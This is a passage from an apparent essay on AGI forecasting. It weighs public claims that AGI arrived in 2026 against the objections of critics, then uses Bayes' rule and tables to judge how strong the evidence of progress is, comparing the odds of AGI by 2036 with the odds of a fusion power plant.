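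### Whether AGI has already arrived

The first premise would be false if AGI already existed. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

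Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support the claim that Astra is AGI. The organization behind ARC-AGI-3 also said it was not making that claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but also suggested that it was more or less here or at least close.

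Critics can also shift their definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus of doing this. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI, but in the argument over Astra he relied on a list of ten requirements, several of which sound more like superintelligence. If skeptics make the goal harder whenever AI gets close to it, predictions can keep failing forever, and the failures stop being evidence about the technology.

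For this reason, we should keep our original definition of AGI as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. By that definition, AGI had not arrived as of November 2026. OpenAI's agents could not complete most research tasks that take a person a few hours, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. LeCun's example of driving is less decisive, because driving also depends on sensors and on what regulators and companies consider safe enough.

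So the run of failures continues, but only for this definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out a lot of what people can do. A forecaster who uses that goal might reasonably think that it is much closer, or that some people will soon agree it has been met. They should then also use a different start date, and higher starting odds because the goal was easier from the beginning.

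AI also differs from fusion in that people argue about whether AGI has been achieved, while nobody argues about whether a fusion power plant exists. People are more likely to argue about whether they have reached a goal when they are close to it, but also when the goal is vague and money depends on the answer. Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. The dispute is therefore only weak evidence that AGI is near.

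### How strong the evidence of progress has to be

We can test the fourth premise by combining the record with the evidence of progress. The *strength* of the evidence is how many times more likely we were to see it if AGI will arrive by the end of 2036 than if it won't. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds of AGI by this number.

With starting odds of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/380, or odds of 1 to 37. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to change this forecast and two others by various amounts. The third column shows the strength needed to cancel the effect of all 71 failures and return the ten-year forecast to its 1956 value.

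| First-trial probability | Ten-year chance in 1956, then at the end of 2026 | To cancel the 71 failures | To reach 25% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91%, then 12% | 72 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 1/50 | 17%, then 8% | 2.4 | 4 | 12 |
| 1/300 | 3.2%, then 2.6% | 1.2 | 12 | 37 |

For someone who starts at 1/300, the record hardly lowers the forecast, so very weak evidence is enough to cancel its effect. Reaching 50% takes much stronger evidence, because this person originally believed that AGI would probably take centuries. The record greatly lowers the forecast only for someone who began with Laplace's extreme optimism, and that person's forecast is still the highest of the three.

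To estimate how strong the actual evidence is, we have to ask how surprising the progress up to 2026 would be if AGI were still more than ten years away. Suppose there was an 80% chance of seeing at least this much progress by now if AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. The result then depends on the corresponding chance if it won't:

| Chance of this much progress if AGI is more than ten years away | Strength | AGI by the end of 2036, starting from 2.6% |
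|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 5% |
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 8 | 18% |
| 2% | 40 | 52% |

Someone who shares LeCun's doubts could choose the first row. On this view, AI was always likely to master tasks with checkable answers long before the other abilities AGI needs, so recent progress is about what we should expect either way. Mowshowitz would presumably choose something beyond the last row. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he considers it a clear mistake to give superintelligence no real chance of arriving as early as 2027.

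I find the third row most reasonable. In 2022 AI researchers underestimated how soon language models would write essays and simple programs, which suggests that most people did not expect this much progress whether or not AGI was near. But we would expect the weak results on judgment and reliability if an important part of the problem remained unsolved, and they make a strength of 40 hard to justify.

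We can't multiply the strengths of the evidence from time horizons, the Capabilities Index and the saturated tests to get a higher number, because they mostly measure the same models, which owe their success to the same methods. If each had a strength of 5 on its own, multiplying them as if they were independent would give 125, but the true combined strength might be only 6 or 7.

New evidence should change a forecast only as much as the evidence is surprising. When METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace. Another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the report gave him much more reason to change his forecast.

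Fusion starts from the same 2.6% chance as AGI. The best evidence for it is that the National Ignition Facility passed breakeven in 2022 and that private investors are paying for new machines. If that evidence has a strength of 3, the chance of a fusion plant by the end of 2036 is about 7%, compared with 18% for AGI at a strength of 8. If SPARC reaches breakeven on schedule, or if AI agents stop becoming more reliable, fusion could easily become the more likely of the two.
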